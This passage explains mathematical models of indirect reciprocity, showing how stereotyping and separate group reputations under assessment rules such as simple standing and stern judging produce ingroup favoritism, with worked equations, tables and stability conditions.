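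Heavy stereotyping also makes cooperation vulnerable to people who never help. Donors who judge by group treat a selfish member as well as a generous one, so helping is rewarded only when a donor consults personal reputations, which happens with probability 1 − p. Leaving out errors and the cost η, a discriminator earns b − c and a lone defector earns bp, so cooperation is stable only if b(1 − p) > c. This is Masuda's condition bθ > c with 1 − p in place of θ. If b = 3 and c = 1, p must stay below two thirds, and Kawakatsu and colleagues found that cooperation was unstable at p = 0.67.

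They compare stereotyping to a Trojan horse because it lets defectors in. When personal reputations are hard to learn, discriminators who always stereotype replace those who never do, and defectors then replace the stereotypers. A separate analysis replaced the defectors with donors who help only their own group. At a high enough η, these donors took over and favoritism became the only stable outcome. The stereotyping in this model was impartial, yet it allowed explicit ingroup bias to spread.

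### Judging a group from personal experience

People also form opinions of groups from their own dealings with members, without gossip. In Montrey and Shultz's simulations, people cooperated far less with outsiders once they could no longer tell one outsider from another. The researchers argue that learning from one's own dealings explains favoritism with fewer assumptions than reputation models do.

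Each person estimates p, the chance that a partner cooperates when she does, and q, the chance that the partner cooperates when she doesn't. She estimates p as (cooperations received when she cooperated + 1) / (times she cooperated + 2), and q in the same way from the times she defected. She cooperates if pb − c > qb. With b = 3 and c = 1, p must exceed q by more than one third.

Suppose a person has cooperated with outsiders four times and got cooperation each time, and has defected twice and got defection each time. Her estimates are p = 5/6 and q = 1/4, a difference of 0.58, so she cooperates. If outsiders then defect three times when she cooperates, p falls to 5/9, the difference falls to 0.31, and she stops cooperating with all outsiders. The result is the same whether one outsider defects three times or three outsiders defect once each. If she kept a separate record for each outsider,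 she might stop cooperating only with those who defected.

The resulting spiral of retaliation does not arise in Masuda's model when everyone uses simple standing or stern judging, because under those rules a group does not lose its good reputation for refusing to help a group with a bad one. People in Montrey and Shultz's model respond to what others did to them and cannot tell retaliation from aggression, much as image scoring treats every refusal alike. This inability to excuse a refusal contributes as much to favoritism in their model as the blurred view of outsiders.

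Some changes to the simulation weakened ingroup favoritism. A higher ratio of benefit to cost raised cooperation with outsiders more than with insiders, because cooperation with insiders was already near its maximum. Dividing the population into more groups also reduced favoritism, since fewer of a person's neighbors then belonged to the same outgroup and a breakdown in cooperation spread to fewer people. Giving each person fewer neighbors had a similar effect with 20 groups but not with two, even when each person had just three neighbors.

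The model has two weaknesses as an explanation of the minimal group results. It depends on people dealing repeatedly with the same partners and learning from what happened, whereas Tajfel's participants divided money once between strangers. It also assumes that people see no differences among outsiders, while Boldry and colleagues found only a small tendency to overlook such differences, and a weaker one in minimal groups. The model fits long contact between established groups better.

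Stewart and Raihani (2023), in *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, asked what attitudes toward groups would evolve if people could copy strategies that do well. They use "group reciprocity" for the practice of treating someone according to how that person's group has behaved. If k of the n group members whom a person deals with helped her last time, she helps a member of that group with probability

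s(k/n) + r

where r is her willingness to help when none of them did, and s measures how strongly she responds to their help. With s = 1 and r = 0, she copies the group's average behavior. Stewart and Raihani call a stereotype positive if members of the group are more likely to get help than not.

Positive stereotypes survived only when people dealt with few members of each group. The limit was about 10 members when help was worth 5 times its cost, and about 50 when it was worth 20 times its cost. One person's selfishness has little effect on how others treat a large group, so that treatment does little to discourage selfishness. In an approximate formula, cooperation's ability to withstand selfish strategies is inversely proportional to the square of the number of members, so doubling that number cuts it to about a quarter.

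People in the model also tended to be too pessimistic, meaning they were less likely to help than the group's record warranted, even when they helped more often than not. A population in which everyone cooperates is stable only if people are at most slightly optimistic, because selfish strategies exploit those who are too willing to help a group that has not helped them. But a population in which nobody cooperates is stable with a wide range of pessimistic strategies. Over long periods, populations switch between the two states, and the average is pessimistic unless cooperation is very robust.

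Stewart and Raihani then let people choose how many others to remember as individuals, and call those others a person's social circle. Remembering an individual takes more mental effort than remembering a group's average behavior. As this extra effort increases, circles shrink and people sort everyone else into fewer, larger categories. When the extra effort is moderate, stereotypes usually remain positive, but people become pessimistic about the groups they stereotype. When it is high, the circles disappear and stereotypes turn negative.

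A sudden change in circumstances can also turn positive stereotypes negative. This happened at intermediate mental costs when the researchers halved the benefit of cooperation, from 5 to 2.5 times its cost, and kept the circles and categories fixed. They suggest that this could help explain why economic crises bring hostility toward outgroups, although a population free to redraw its circles and categories might eventually recover.

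In the model, people treat acquaintances differently from everyone else, rather than insiders differently from outsiders in the usual sense. The model assumes at first that acquaintances always cooperate, though relaxing this assumption made little difference. It can account for ingroup favoritism if most of the people someone knows individually belong to their own group, which is common outside the laboratory but does not happen in a minimal group experiment.

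### Stereotypes about strategies

People can also be stereotyped by their strategy, as in *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* by Wei and colleagues. A strategy's standing is the share of people with a good reputation in a population where everyone follows it. When a rare newcomer with a different strategy meets a resident, the newcomer relies on the standing of the residents' strategy with probability ν, and on the recipient's own reputation otherwise.

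Wei and colleagues searched for stable pairs of a norm and a strategy that sustain some cooperation, allowing observers to consider the donor's reputation as well as the recipient's. When help gave the recipient 1.5 times what the donor gave up and both kinds of error occurred at a rate of 2%, they found 25 such pairs without stereotyping, 44 when ν was 0.2, and 60 when it was 1. All 25 remained stable with stereotyping. Eight of the new pairs performed almost as well as the "leading eight", which earlier researchers had found best at sustaining cooperation. Each of these new pairs has the same norm as one of the leading eight and differs from it only in what a donor with a bad reputation does on meeting a recipient who also has one.

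This result need not contradict the finding that stereotyping undermines cooperation, because different people stereotype in the two models. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, most donors stereotype in the populations that collapse. In Wei and colleagues' model, only the rare newcomers do, while the residents still judge individuals. A newcomer who stereotypes will sometimes refuse a person in good standing or help one in bad standing, which probably makes it harder for the newcomer to outdo the residents. This helps strategies that already resist defectors, who never help, and that would otherwise lose only to other cooperative strategies. Stereotyping gives no added protection against defectors, because they ignore reputations anyway.

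Stereotypes of this kind could favor one group over another only if the groups behaved differently. If everyone follows the same action rule and the same assessment rule, both groups have the same reputation, so a donor who relied on group reputation would have no reason to prefer insiders.

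## The model in which each group keeps its own reputations

Nakamura and Masuda gave each person a separate reputation in every group, instead of a group reputation shared by many people. The size of the resulting ingroup bias depends mainly on the observers' assessment rule.

### Who judges whom

The population is infinitely large and consists of M ≥ 2 groups of equal size. In each round a random donor meets a random recipient, who belongs to the donor's group with probability θ. Every donor is a discriminator who consults her own group's record.

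Each group has one observer, who stands in for gossip within the group. All M observers see what the donor did. Each judges the act by the shared assessment rule, using their own group's opinion of the recipient, and independently makes an assessment error with probability μ. Everyone in the group accepts the observer's verdict, which replaces their previous opinion of the donor.

Suppose Anna belongs to the first of three groups and helps Ben, whom all three groups regard as good. Each group's observer should record her as good, but the third group's observer mistakenly records her as bad. Discriminators in the third group will now refuse to help Anna until she next acts as a donor, while everyone else will help her.

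With ten groups, a person can have any of 1,024 combinations of good and bad reputations, but two numbers are enough to calculate the bias because the groups are the same size and use the same rule. Let x be the share of people whom their own group regards as good, and y the share whom a given other group regards as good. Discriminators help exactly the people their group regards as good, so they help insiders at rate x and outsiders at rate y, and the ingroup bias ρ is x − y.

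The model's results describe an equilibrium, in which people gain good reputations as fast as others lose them. The model assumes that reputations settle long before anyone changes strategy, which is reasonable if people meet many times before they reconsider how to behave. Nakamura and Masuda found only one stable equilibrium under each rule. In *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity*, Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024) later proved that reputations settle at a single equilibrium under the standard rules in the two extreme cases, where everyone shares one record or everyone judges privately.

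### Five situations

The observer and the recipient may each belong to the donor's group or to another one. This gives five situations, and in each the donor and the observer may look up the recipient in the same record or in different ones.

| Observer's group | Recipient's group | How often such an observer sees this | Chance that the donor sees the recipient as good | Chance that the observer does |
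|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's | Donor's | θ | x | Same record |
| Donor's | Another | 1 − θ | y | Same record |
| Another | Donor's | θ | x | y |
| Another | Observer's | (1 − θ)/(M − 1) | y | x |
| Another | A third group | (1 − θ)(M − 2)/(M − 1) | y | y |

If θ is 0.6 and there are ten groups, an observer from outside the donor's group sees the donor meet a member of her own group 60% of the time, a member of the observer's group about 4% of the time, and someone from a third group about 36% of the time. With only two groups, the donor meets a member of the observer's group 40% of the time.

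The equations combine these situations with the assessment rule. Let Φ(help, good) be the chance that an observer records a donor as good after she helps someone the observer regards as good, and define Φ for the other three combinations in the same way. Φ is 1 − μ if the rule approves of the act and μ if it does not. Let h be the chance that the donor's group regards the recipient as good:

h = θx + (1 − θ)y

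When the observer belongs to the donor's group, he sees her help people he regards as good and refuse people he regards as bad, and never the reverse. At equilibrium, therefore:

x = h·Φ(help, good) + (1 − h)·Φ(refuse, bad)

An observer from another group may disagree with the donor about the recipient, so all four combinations can occur. Suppose the donor's group regards the recipient as good with probability p, and the observer's group does so with probability q. The chance that the observer records the donor as good is then:

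F(p, q) = pq·Φ(help, good) + p(1 − q)·Φ(help, bad) + (1 − p)q·Φ(refuse, good) + (1 − p)(1 − q)·Φ(refuse, bad)

The equation for y averages this over the last three rows of the table:

y = θ·F(x, y) + ((1 − θ)/(M − 1))·F(y, x) + ((1 − θ)(M − 2)/(M − 1))·F(y, y)

Multiplying p by q assumes that one group's opinion of a person is independent of another group's. This is a mean-field approximation, which replaces the pattern of who thinks what about whom with averages. If two groups each regard 10% of a third group's members as bad, the approximation implies that both regard only 1% of the members as bad. The real overlap could be larger, since both groups watched the same acts.

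### Solving for each rule

Under image scoring, observers from every group judge an act the same way, so x and y both equal h(1 − μ) + (1 − h)μ. Since h also equals this value, its only solution is one half. Donors help half of insiders and half of outsiders, so the bias is zero. Two groups disagree about a person only when one of their observers makes a mistake. With μ = 0.01, they agree about 98% of people, and half of those people have a bad reputation in both groups.

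Under simple standing, a group approves of whatever its own discriminators do, so they get a bad reputation there only by mistake, and x = 1 − μ. An outside observer also disapproves when the donor refuses someone he regards as good. If errors are rare, the share of outsiders with a bad reputation, 1 − y, is approximately:

1 − y ≈ μ + θμ + (1 − θ)(1 − y)

The term μ covers the outside observer's own mistakes. The term θμ covers donors who refuse a member of their own group because their observer recorded that person's reputation wrongly. The last term covers donors who refuse an outsider because their own group thinks badly of him. Solving for y gives 1 − μ(1 + θ)/θ, so the bias is about μ/θ.

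With μ = 0.01 and θ = 0.6, about 97.3% of outsiders have a good reputation, compared with 99% of insiders, and the bias is about 0.017. The formula is less accurate when people rarely meet insiders, because it leaves out terms that are no longer small. With two groups and θ = 0.1, it gives a bias of 0.10, while the full equation gives 0.076.

Stern judging gives the same inside share, 1 − μ, for the same reason. But an outside observer now approves only if he and the donor agree about the recipient. If they agree, she helps someone he thinks is good or refuses someone he thinks is bad, and he approves. If they disagree, she refuses someone he thinks is good or helps someone he thinks is bad, and he disapproves.

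Suppose each group regards half of all outsiders as good. When the observer is from outside the donor's group, the recipient must be an outsider to at least one of them. That one is equally likely to regard the recipient as good or bad, so the donor and observer agree about the recipient half the time. The observer therefore approves of the donor half the time. The observer's mistakes do not change this, because they turn as many good verdicts into bad ones as bad into good. So y = 1/2 is a solution for any number of groups, any θ and any μ.

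It is also the only possible solution when observers make mistakes. Write y as 1/2 + d, and let s be the chance that the recipient belongs to either the donor's group or the observer's. The equation for y becomes:

d = (1 − 2μ)·(s(1 − 2μ)d + 2(1 − s)d²)

Either d is zero, or d is greater than 1/2. The second would mean that more than 100% of outsiders have a good reputation.

The bias under stern judging is therefore 1/2 − μ for any θ, or 0.49 when μ = 0.01. It gets slightly larger as mistakes become rarer, because rarer mistakes improve insiders' reputations and leave outsiders' at one half. But if there were no mistakes and the groups started with identical records, the bias would be zero.

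### How much people help overall

The overall rate of helping, which Nakamura and Masuda call cooperativeness and write as ψ, is the chance of helping an insider times θ, plus the chance of helping an outsider times 1 − θ. It equals h above. Under stern judging:

ψ = θ(1 − μ) + (1 − θ)/2 = (1 + θ)/2 − μθ

The paper's text has a plus sign before μθ, but its table of results has the minus sign that the definition requires. With the minus sign, θ = 0.6 and μ = 0.01 give 0.794. Out of 1,000 meetings, donors help in 594 of the 600 with insiders and 200 of the 400 with outsiders.

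The table below gives the results for all three rules at these values of θ and μ. The last column again assumes b = 3 and c = 1, so the payoff is 2ψ.

| Assessment rule | Help for insiders (x) | Help for outsiders (y) | Ingroup bias (ρ) | Help overall (ψ) | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Simple standing | 0.99 | 0.973 | 0.017 | 0.983 | 1.97 |
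| Stern judging | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.794 | 1.59 |

Simple standing and stern judging differ only in how observers treat a donor who helps someone with a bad reputation. This difference makes the bias about 30 times as large under stern judging, because a disagreement about the recipient's reputation then hurts the donor whether she helps or refuses. Under simple standing, it hurts her only if she refuses.

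Meeting insiders more often reduces the bias under simple standing but not under stern judging, where it stays at 0.49. People still help more overall under stern judging because fewer of their meetings are with outsiders. They help about 60% of the time if θ is 0.2 and 94% if θ is 0.9. People treat outsiders the same way at both values of θ, so counting only acts of help could make the population with θ at 0.9 look less biased.

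These figures describe a population made up entirely of discriminators. Whether discriminators would resist invasion by people who always help or people who never help depends on b, c, θ and M.

### Whether the approximation matters

Under simple standing and stern judging, a group marks its own members as bad only by mistake, and its observer's mistakes are independent of what other groups think. Multiplying the two probabilities is therefore exact in the situations where the recipient belongs to the donor's group or the observer's. It is an approximation only when the recipient belongs to a third group, which cannot happen if there are just two groups.

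Averages leave out how reputations vary from person to person, and with more groups this could in principle distort the result. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022) studied this variation in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*. In their model everyone judges privately, and a person's "goodness" is the share of the population that thinks well of them. They simulated 500 people whose acts and judgments each went wrong 10% of the time. Under the simple standing norm, people differed widely in goodness, so knowing one observer's opinion of a person helped to predict another's.

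Such overlap should make the bias under simple standing smaller than the published formula predicts. If Anna refuses someone whom two other groups regard as good, both groups think badly of her. When a member of one of them then refuses Anna, the other group approves, whereas the approximation often counts this as a disagreement. With very many groups, μ = 0.01 and θ = 0.6, accounting for the overlap reduces the bias from 0.017 to about 0.010. This difference is tiny compared with the bias of 0.49 under stern judging.

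The value of one half under stern judging does not depend on the approximation that opinions are independent. Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, showed this for a population without groups, in which everyone judges for themselves and some people may miss any given act. Instead of assuming independence, they calculated how often two people both think well of the same third person, and found that people regard one another as good exactly half the time unless everyone sees every act and nobody ever misjudges one. Private judges in that population are in the same position as outside groups in Nakamura and Masuda's model.

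Nakamura and Masuda also checked their formulas by simulation. They modeled 1,000 discriminators split into two or ten equal groups, with μ = 0.01 and various values of θ, and tracked each person's reputation in each group. Nobody had a reputation at first. Donors helped anyone without one, and observers judged those early acts by image scoring. Each run had 100,000 rounds with one donor per round, so each person was the donor about 100 times, and the results were averaged over 100 runs. The overall rate of helping and the bias were both close to what the formulas predicted.

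The simulation tracked individual reputations, so it did not need the mean-field approximation. Its match with the equations is therefore good evidence that the approximation introduces little error. The match provides no evidence that people behave this way, because the simulated donors and observers followed the rules the equations assume.

### When donors fail to help by mistake

Nakamura and Masuda repeated the simulation with ten groups and donors who failed in 1% or 10% of their attempts to help. Both the overall rate of helping and the bias fell under simple standing and stern judging, but the bias remained small under simple standing and large under stern judging.

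Failures lower the bias because they give a group a reason to disapprove of its own members. If ε is the chance that an attempt fails, the share of insiders with a good reputation drops from 1 − μ to:

x = 1 − μ − ε(1 − 2μ)h

Under stern judging with θ = 0.6 and μ = 0.01, this share falls from 99% to about 92% when 10% of attempts fail. Other groups see the same failures, and those that think well of the recipient also disapprove. But they already think badly of half of all outsiders, so failures lower their opinion of donors less.

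Honest failures have a different effect in the model by Kessinger and colleagues, where each group judges a person by a different act. One group may see Anna fail to help while another sees her help, so failures make the groups disagree more. In their example with two equal groups, removing failures would narrow the gap between insiders and outsiders from 6 to about 3.5 percentage points under simple standing, and from 50 to 48 points under stern judging. So whether honest failures reduce or increase favoritism depends on whether the groups witness the same events.

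### What outsiders get to see

The groups in Nakamura and Masuda's model don't share opinions, but every observer sees every act, including those between members of another group. In the example with θ = 0.6, these within-group acts make up most of what outside observers see. Real groups that hardly talk to each other may also see little of each other's private dealings. In Masuda's earlier model of group reputation, other groups ignored within-group acts.

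Suppose instead that each outside observer judges only what a donor does to members of the observer's own group. This leaves only F(y, x) in the equation for y. Under stern judging nothing changes, because each of the three situations gives one half on its own. Under simple standing, the bias rises from less than 0.02 to about one third. Once Anna has refused a member of another group whom that group regards as good, that group's observer does not judge how she later helps members of her own group. She can recover her reputation there only by dealing with its members, and her own group may be wrong about some of them too. Favoritism is therefore weak under simple standing only if groups watch one another closely, but strong under stern judging either way.

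### Why the favoritism is never total

Nakamura and Masuda describe the result as partial ingroup favoritism because donors still help some outsiders. The bias stays below one half under every rule they studied. A population that helped every insider and no outsider would have a bias of 1. At θ = 0.6, its payoff would be 1.2 per round, compared with 1.59 under stern judging. Their model cannot produce such a population while donors and observers follow a single standard.

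In Masuda's model of group reputation, donors who helped half of outsiders treated every member of a given outgroup alike. In this model, donors follow no rule about groups. A donor may help one member of an outgroup and refuse the next, and the person she refuses may have a good reputation in a third group.

Total hostility between groups could not last, even if the population began with it. Suppose two groups use stern judging and each regards all of the other's members as bad. Anna helps members of her own group, whom the other group considers bad, and refuses to help members of the other group, whom it considers good, so the other group disapproves of everything she does. Without mistakes, this would continue forever. But the other group's observer sometimes errs in Anna's favor, and her own group's mistakes sometimes lead her to do something the other group approves of. With μ = 0.01,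 the share of outsiders with a good reputation at first rises by about two percentage points each time everyone has acted once as donor, and it continues toward one half. With three or more groups, the hostility fades faster, because when two groups both regard a third as bad, each approves when the other's members refuse to help it.

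## How one mistaken judgment grows into a lasting bias

Observers in Nakamura and Masuda's model misjudge about one act in a hundred, yet under stern judging each group ends up giving half of all outsiders a bad reputation. The equilibrium formulas give this figure but don't show how a population reaches it. Following a single mistake from person to person shows where the other bad reputations come from and why nearly all of them fall on outsiders.

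Suppose there are three groups and everyone has a good reputation in all of them. Ann, a member of group 1, helps somebody, and group 2's observer wrongly records her as bad. This could be an assessment error, in which the observer stores the wrong verdict, or a perception error, in which the observer misreads what Ann did. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) distinguishes these errors and notes that they play similar roles when nearly everyone has a good reputation.

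Suppose also that no observer makes another mistake. Until Ann next acts as a donor, groups 1 and 3 regard her as good and group 2 regards her as bad. The table shows what happens if a member of each group meets her in the meantime.

| Donor | What the donor does | Group 1's verdict on the donor | Group 2's verdict | Group 3's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, group 1 | Helps Ann | Good | Bad under stern judging, good under simple standing | Good |
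| Cat, group 2 | Refuses Ann | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Dan, group 3 | Helps Ann | Good | Bad under stern judging, good under simple standing | Good |

Bob consults group 1's record, finds that Ann is good, and helps her. Group 2's observer sees this, but group 2 has mistakenly recorded Ann as bad. Under stern judging, the observer disapproves of Bob's help, so he also gets a bad reputation in group 2. Under simple standing, the observer approves, and the mistake harms only Ann.

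Cat relies on group 2's record and refuses. Her own group approves, but groups 1 and 3 see her refuse a person in good standing, which is bad under both rules. Cat has lost her good reputation in two groups because of the original mistake, even though she followed the common rule.

### Why insiders keep their good reputations

All three donors still have a good reputation in their own group, because the group's observer judges them by the same record they acted on. If that record is wrong, a donor acts wrongly by other groups' standards, but her own group still approves.

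This also holds when a group is mistaken about its own member. If group 1, rather than group 2, had wrongly recorded Ann as bad, Bob would refuse to help her with his own group's approval, and groups 2 and 3 would condemn him. A group's errors about its own members therefore damage those members' reputations in other groups, but within the group they damage only the person misjudged, and only until she next acts as a donor.

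Under stern judging, two groups will agree about a donor afterwards if they agree about the recipient, and disagree otherwise. Bae, Shimada and Baek (2024) write this rule as a multiplication in *Exact Cluster Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity in Complete Graphs*. If +1 is a good opinion and −1 a bad one, an observer's new opinion of the donor is the observer's opinion of the recipient times the donor's opinion of the recipient. So if the observer and the donor both have a bad opinion of the recipient, the observer will have a good opinion of the donor.

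Disagreement about donors leads to favoritism only because a donor's own group never thinks badly of her, except when a new error occurs.

### How many bad reputations follow from one

Whether Ann's bad reputation spreads or dies out depends on how many other bad reputations it causes before it disappears. Her reputation in group 2 lasts until she next acts as a donor. People are donors as often as they are recipients, so on average she is a recipient once before then. The donor she meets belongs to her own group with probability θ, and to any particular other group with probability (1 − θ)/(M − 1), where M is the number of groups.

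Under simple standing, only a donor from group 2 is harmed by meeting her. All M − 1 other groups then think badly of that donor. The expected number of new bad reputations, counting each group's opinion separately, is:

(M − 1) × (1 − θ)/(M − 1) = 1 − θ

Stern judging adds the donors from every group except group 2. They help Ann and lose their good reputation in group 2, which adds one bad reputation each time. The expected number becomes:

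(1 − θ) + 1 − (1 − θ)/(M − 1) = 2 − θ − (1 − θ)/(M − 1)

With three groups and θ = 0.5, Ann's donor comes from her own group half the time and from each of the other two groups a quarter of the time. Simple standing produces 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 new bad reputations on average, and stern judging produces 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.25.

If each mistaken bad reputation leads to fewer than one more on average, the damage shrinks at each step. Under simple standing with θ = 0.5, one mistaken bad reputation leads on average to half of another, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of 2 including the original. The general total is 1/θ, which is why the bias under simple standing is about μ/θ. If each mistaken bad reputation leads to more than one other on average, the damage grows, at least at first. This happens under stern judging whenever there are three or more groups and people sometimes meet outsiders.

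The table gives the chance that an outside observer will think badly of a donor when a small share z of outsiders has a bad reputation, all insiders have a good reputation, and there are no new errors. Terms in z² are left out. Nakamura and Masuda do not report these numbers, but the numbers follow from their equation for outsiders' reputations.

| Recipient's group | How often | Simple standing | Stern judging |
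|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's | θ | 0 | z |
| Observer's | (1 − θ)/(M − 1) | z | z |
| A third group | (1 − θ)(M − 2)/(M − 1) | z | 2z |

Multiplying each chance by how often its situation arises and adding the results gives z times the two numbers above. One entry is 2z because either the donor's group or the observer's group may be wrong about a member of a third group, and stern judging gives the donor a bad reputation in either case.

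### Why mistakes accumulate instead of exploding

The equation applies the same multiplier to every later bad reputation, but that multiplier is accurate only for a fresh mistake such as the one about Ann. If it stayed accurate, the damage under stern judging would keep compounding until a large share of outsiders had bad reputations.

After that, the overlap between groups' opinions matters, but the equation leaves it out. For example, groups 1 and 3 both think badly of Cat, so group 1 approves if Dan refuses her, but the equation treats many cases like this as disagreements.

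Ann is a recipient once, on average, before she acts again. Under the rule about disagreement, she therefore passes the disagreement between group 2 and the other groups to one donor on average, who passes it to one more, so the expected number of people the groups disagree about stays at one. If that person belongs to group 1 or 3, one group thinks badly of him, and if he belongs to group 2, two groups do. With θ = 0.5, the expected number of bad reputations rises from 1 to 1.25, then to 1.31, and levels off at 1.33, when the person is equally likely to come from any of the three groups.

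Most individual mistakes disappear. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) analyzed a population of N people who each hold their own opinions and see every act. Everyone starts out thinking well of everyone else, except for one person who mistakenly thinks badly of one other. Under simple standing, the population always returns to full agreement. Under stern judging, it returns to full agreement with probability 1 − 1/N. Otherwise, the person who made the mistake and all the others end up thinking badly of each other.

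With 50 people, the mistake disappears 98% of the time, after about 175 acts on average, and spreads to everyone 2% of the time. It therefore ends up affecting one person on average (2% of 50), which matches the count above.

The bias lasts because observers keep making new mistakes. This is easiest to see with two groups, where Nakamura and Masuda's equation is exact. The multiplier under stern judging is then exactly 1 for any θ. If Ann's donor is Bob, he loses his good reputation in group 2, and if it is Cat, she loses hers in group 1. Each bad reputation leads to one more on average, and new errors add to the total. The share z changes at the rate:

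dz/dt = 2μ(1 − μ)(1 − 2z)

One unit of time is a turn, in which everyone acts as a donor once on average. If μ = 0.01 and no outsiders start with a bad reputation, the share who have one, z, at first rises by about two percentage points per turn. One point comes from observers who misjudge outsiders, and the other from groups that misjudge their own members. The share reaches about 16% after 10 turns, 25% after 18, 43% after 50, and 49% after 100.

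The rise slows because errors begin to cancel one another, and it stops at one half. For example, if group 2 already thinks badly of Ann, another error by its observer can restore her good reputation.

More groups do not make bad reputations spread faster among outsiders. For three groups with θ = 0.5, a quarter of outsiders have bad reputations after about 8 turns in the approximate equation, but allowing for the overlap between groups' opinions raises this to about 18 turns, as with two groups. In both calculations, the share of outsiders with bad reputations ends at one half.

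### What the figure of one half means

In the long run under stern judging, a group's opinions of outsiders match those of the outsiders' own group only half the time, no better than chance. Almost all outsiders have good reputations in their own group, but donors from other groups refuse to help them half the time.

The groups' opinions of a person also become unrelated to each other. With ten groups, the chance that all nine other groups think well of her is about one in 500. Which groups think badly of her depends on a long chain of earlier recipients and errors that she had no part in.

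The record is not much better at identifying selfish people. Suppose one outsider never helps anybody, while everyone else is a discriminator. With ten groups and θ = 0.6, another group thinks well of him about 48% of the time, compared with 50% for an outsider who follows the rule. He is easier to spot with two groups, where the figure is 31%. The observer's group reliably knows only its own members' reputations, so it can recognize his selfishness only when he refuses one of them, and with ten groups it seldom sees him meet one.

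A group's knowledge of outsiders decays while its knowledge of insiders stays accurate, but this decay can also happen without groups. Uchida and Sasaki found the same half among people judging privately. They attribute this to stern judging having no way to repair a mismatch between two observers. They simulated 100 people who all started with good reputations, each of whom saw 99% of acts and misjudged 1%. After 50 acts, almost everyone still agreed about each person. After 5,000 acts, or about 50 per person, opinions were completely disordered.

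If errors are very rare, the population settles down between one mistake and the next. Bae and colleagues proved that a large population whose members judge one another privately, using stern judging, then almost always splits into two camps. Members think well of everyone in their own camp and badly of everyone in the other. A single mistake moves at most one person from one camp to the other.

In the long run, every way of dividing the population into two camps is equally likely. Ten people can be divided in 512 ways, and only one of these is universal goodwill, where one camp is empty, so universal goodwill is rare. Average goodwill is again one half, since two people picked at random are in the same camp half the time.

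### Mixing stern and lenient judgment

Stern judging and simple standing differ only in how observers judge a donor who helps a bad recipient, and that judgment is decisive in other models too. Bae and colleagues compared stern judging with another of the leading eight rules, identical except that a good donor keeps a good reputation after helping a bad recipient. Under that rule, large populations return to universal goodwill. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, which lets reputations vary by degrees, likewise finds that the key factor in how quickly a population recovers from a single disagreement is how observers judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient.

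Nakamura and Masuda tested cases between simple standing and stern judging with a mixed rule. Each time an observer judges an act, he uses stern judging with probability α and simple standing otherwise, independently of observers in other groups. A donor who helps a bad recipient therefore loses her good reputation with a probability of about α.

As α rises, people help less overall and the ingroup bias grows. The multiplier shows why. Only the stern judgments penalize Bob and Dan for helping Ann, so their part of the count shrinks by a factor of α:

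(1 − θ) + α × (1 − (1 − θ)/(M − 1))

With two groups, this simplifies to 1 − θ(1 − α), which is below one unless observers always judge sternly. The table gives solutions to the paper's equations for two groups with θ = 0.6 and μ = 0.01.

| Probability of stern judging (α) | New bad reputations caused by each one | Help for outsiders | Ingroup bias (ρ) | Help overall (ψ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.016 | 0.98 |
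| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.044 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.994 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

The bias rises slowly at first and then steeply as observers judge sternly more often. Judging sternly half the time (α = 0.5) produces less than a tenth of the full bias, and it takes about 94% of the time to produce half. Each bad reputation leads to about 3, including itself, when α is 0.5, about 17 when it is 0.9, and about 167 when it is 0.99. A little leniency therefore removes much of the favoritism, because a mistake has many chances to be stopped before it spreads far.

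With many groups, the paper's equations give a larger bias at intermediate values of α than with two groups. For an unlimited number of groups and θ = 0.6, the multiplier is above one when α is above 0.6, and the bias at α = 0.8 is about 0.30, compared with 0.11 for two. The 0.30 figure is probably too high, because the equations again ignore the overlap between groups' opinions. Nakamura and Masuda simulated the two pure rules but report no simulation of the mixed one, so the two-group figures are more reliable.

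## When the bias survives competition, and what weakens it

The calculations so far describe populations made up entirely of discriminators. If people copy whoever earns more, the bias lasts only while discriminators do better than people who always help and people who never help. Nakamura and Masuda derived the conditions for this, which depend on b/c, how often people meet insiders (θ) and, under stern judging, the number of groups (M).

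### When discriminators hold their ground

Under simple standing, the threat comes from people who always help. They differ from discriminators only in the meetings where a discriminator would refuse, which are a share μ/θ of the total. Helping in those meetings costs them c each time. In return, outsiders never see them refuse anyone, so they have a good reputation among outsiders more often, again by μ/θ. Since outsiders are the donors in a share 1 − θ of the meetings where they might receive help, always helping changes their payoff by:

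(μ/θ) × (b(1 − θ) − c)

This is negative as long as b/c is below 1/(1 − θ). People who never help earn less than discriminators whenever b is greater than c, so discriminators are stable if b/c lies between 1 and 1/(1 − θ), which is 2.5 when θ = 0.6. The earlier examples used b = 3 and c = 1, which puts b/c above that limit, so unconditional helpers can invade, although they gain only 0.003 per round when μ = 0.01.

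The invasion soon stops. As unconditional helpers spread, fewer donors consider reputations, so a slightly better reputation brings less help. To the same approximation, the two kinds earn equal payoffs when discriminators make up c/(b(1 − θ)) of the population, or 83% in this example. The ingroup bias, already small at 0.017, falls to about 0.010.

Under stern judging, the threat usually comes from people who never help. Suppose there are ten groups, θ = 0.6, and errors are too rare to affect the payoffs directly. A discriminator gets help from every insider and half of outsiders, which is 80% of the time. A defector's own group approves of him only when he refuses an outsider it regards as bad, so 20% of the time. Other groups approve of him about 48% of the time, and overall he gets help in 31% of meetings. The discriminator's extra help is worth 0.49b, and giving help costs her 0.8c,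 so she does better if b/c is above 1.64. In general, b/c must exceed:

(M − 1)(1 + θ) / (1 + (M − 3)θ + Mθ²)

As the number of groups grows, this floor on b/c approaches 1/θ, which is 1.67 at θ = 0.6. With many groups, outsiders think almost as well of a defector as of anyone else, so only insiders respond to his conduct, and they provide a share θ of the help he might receive. The limit is the condition bθ > c from Masuda's model of group reputation.

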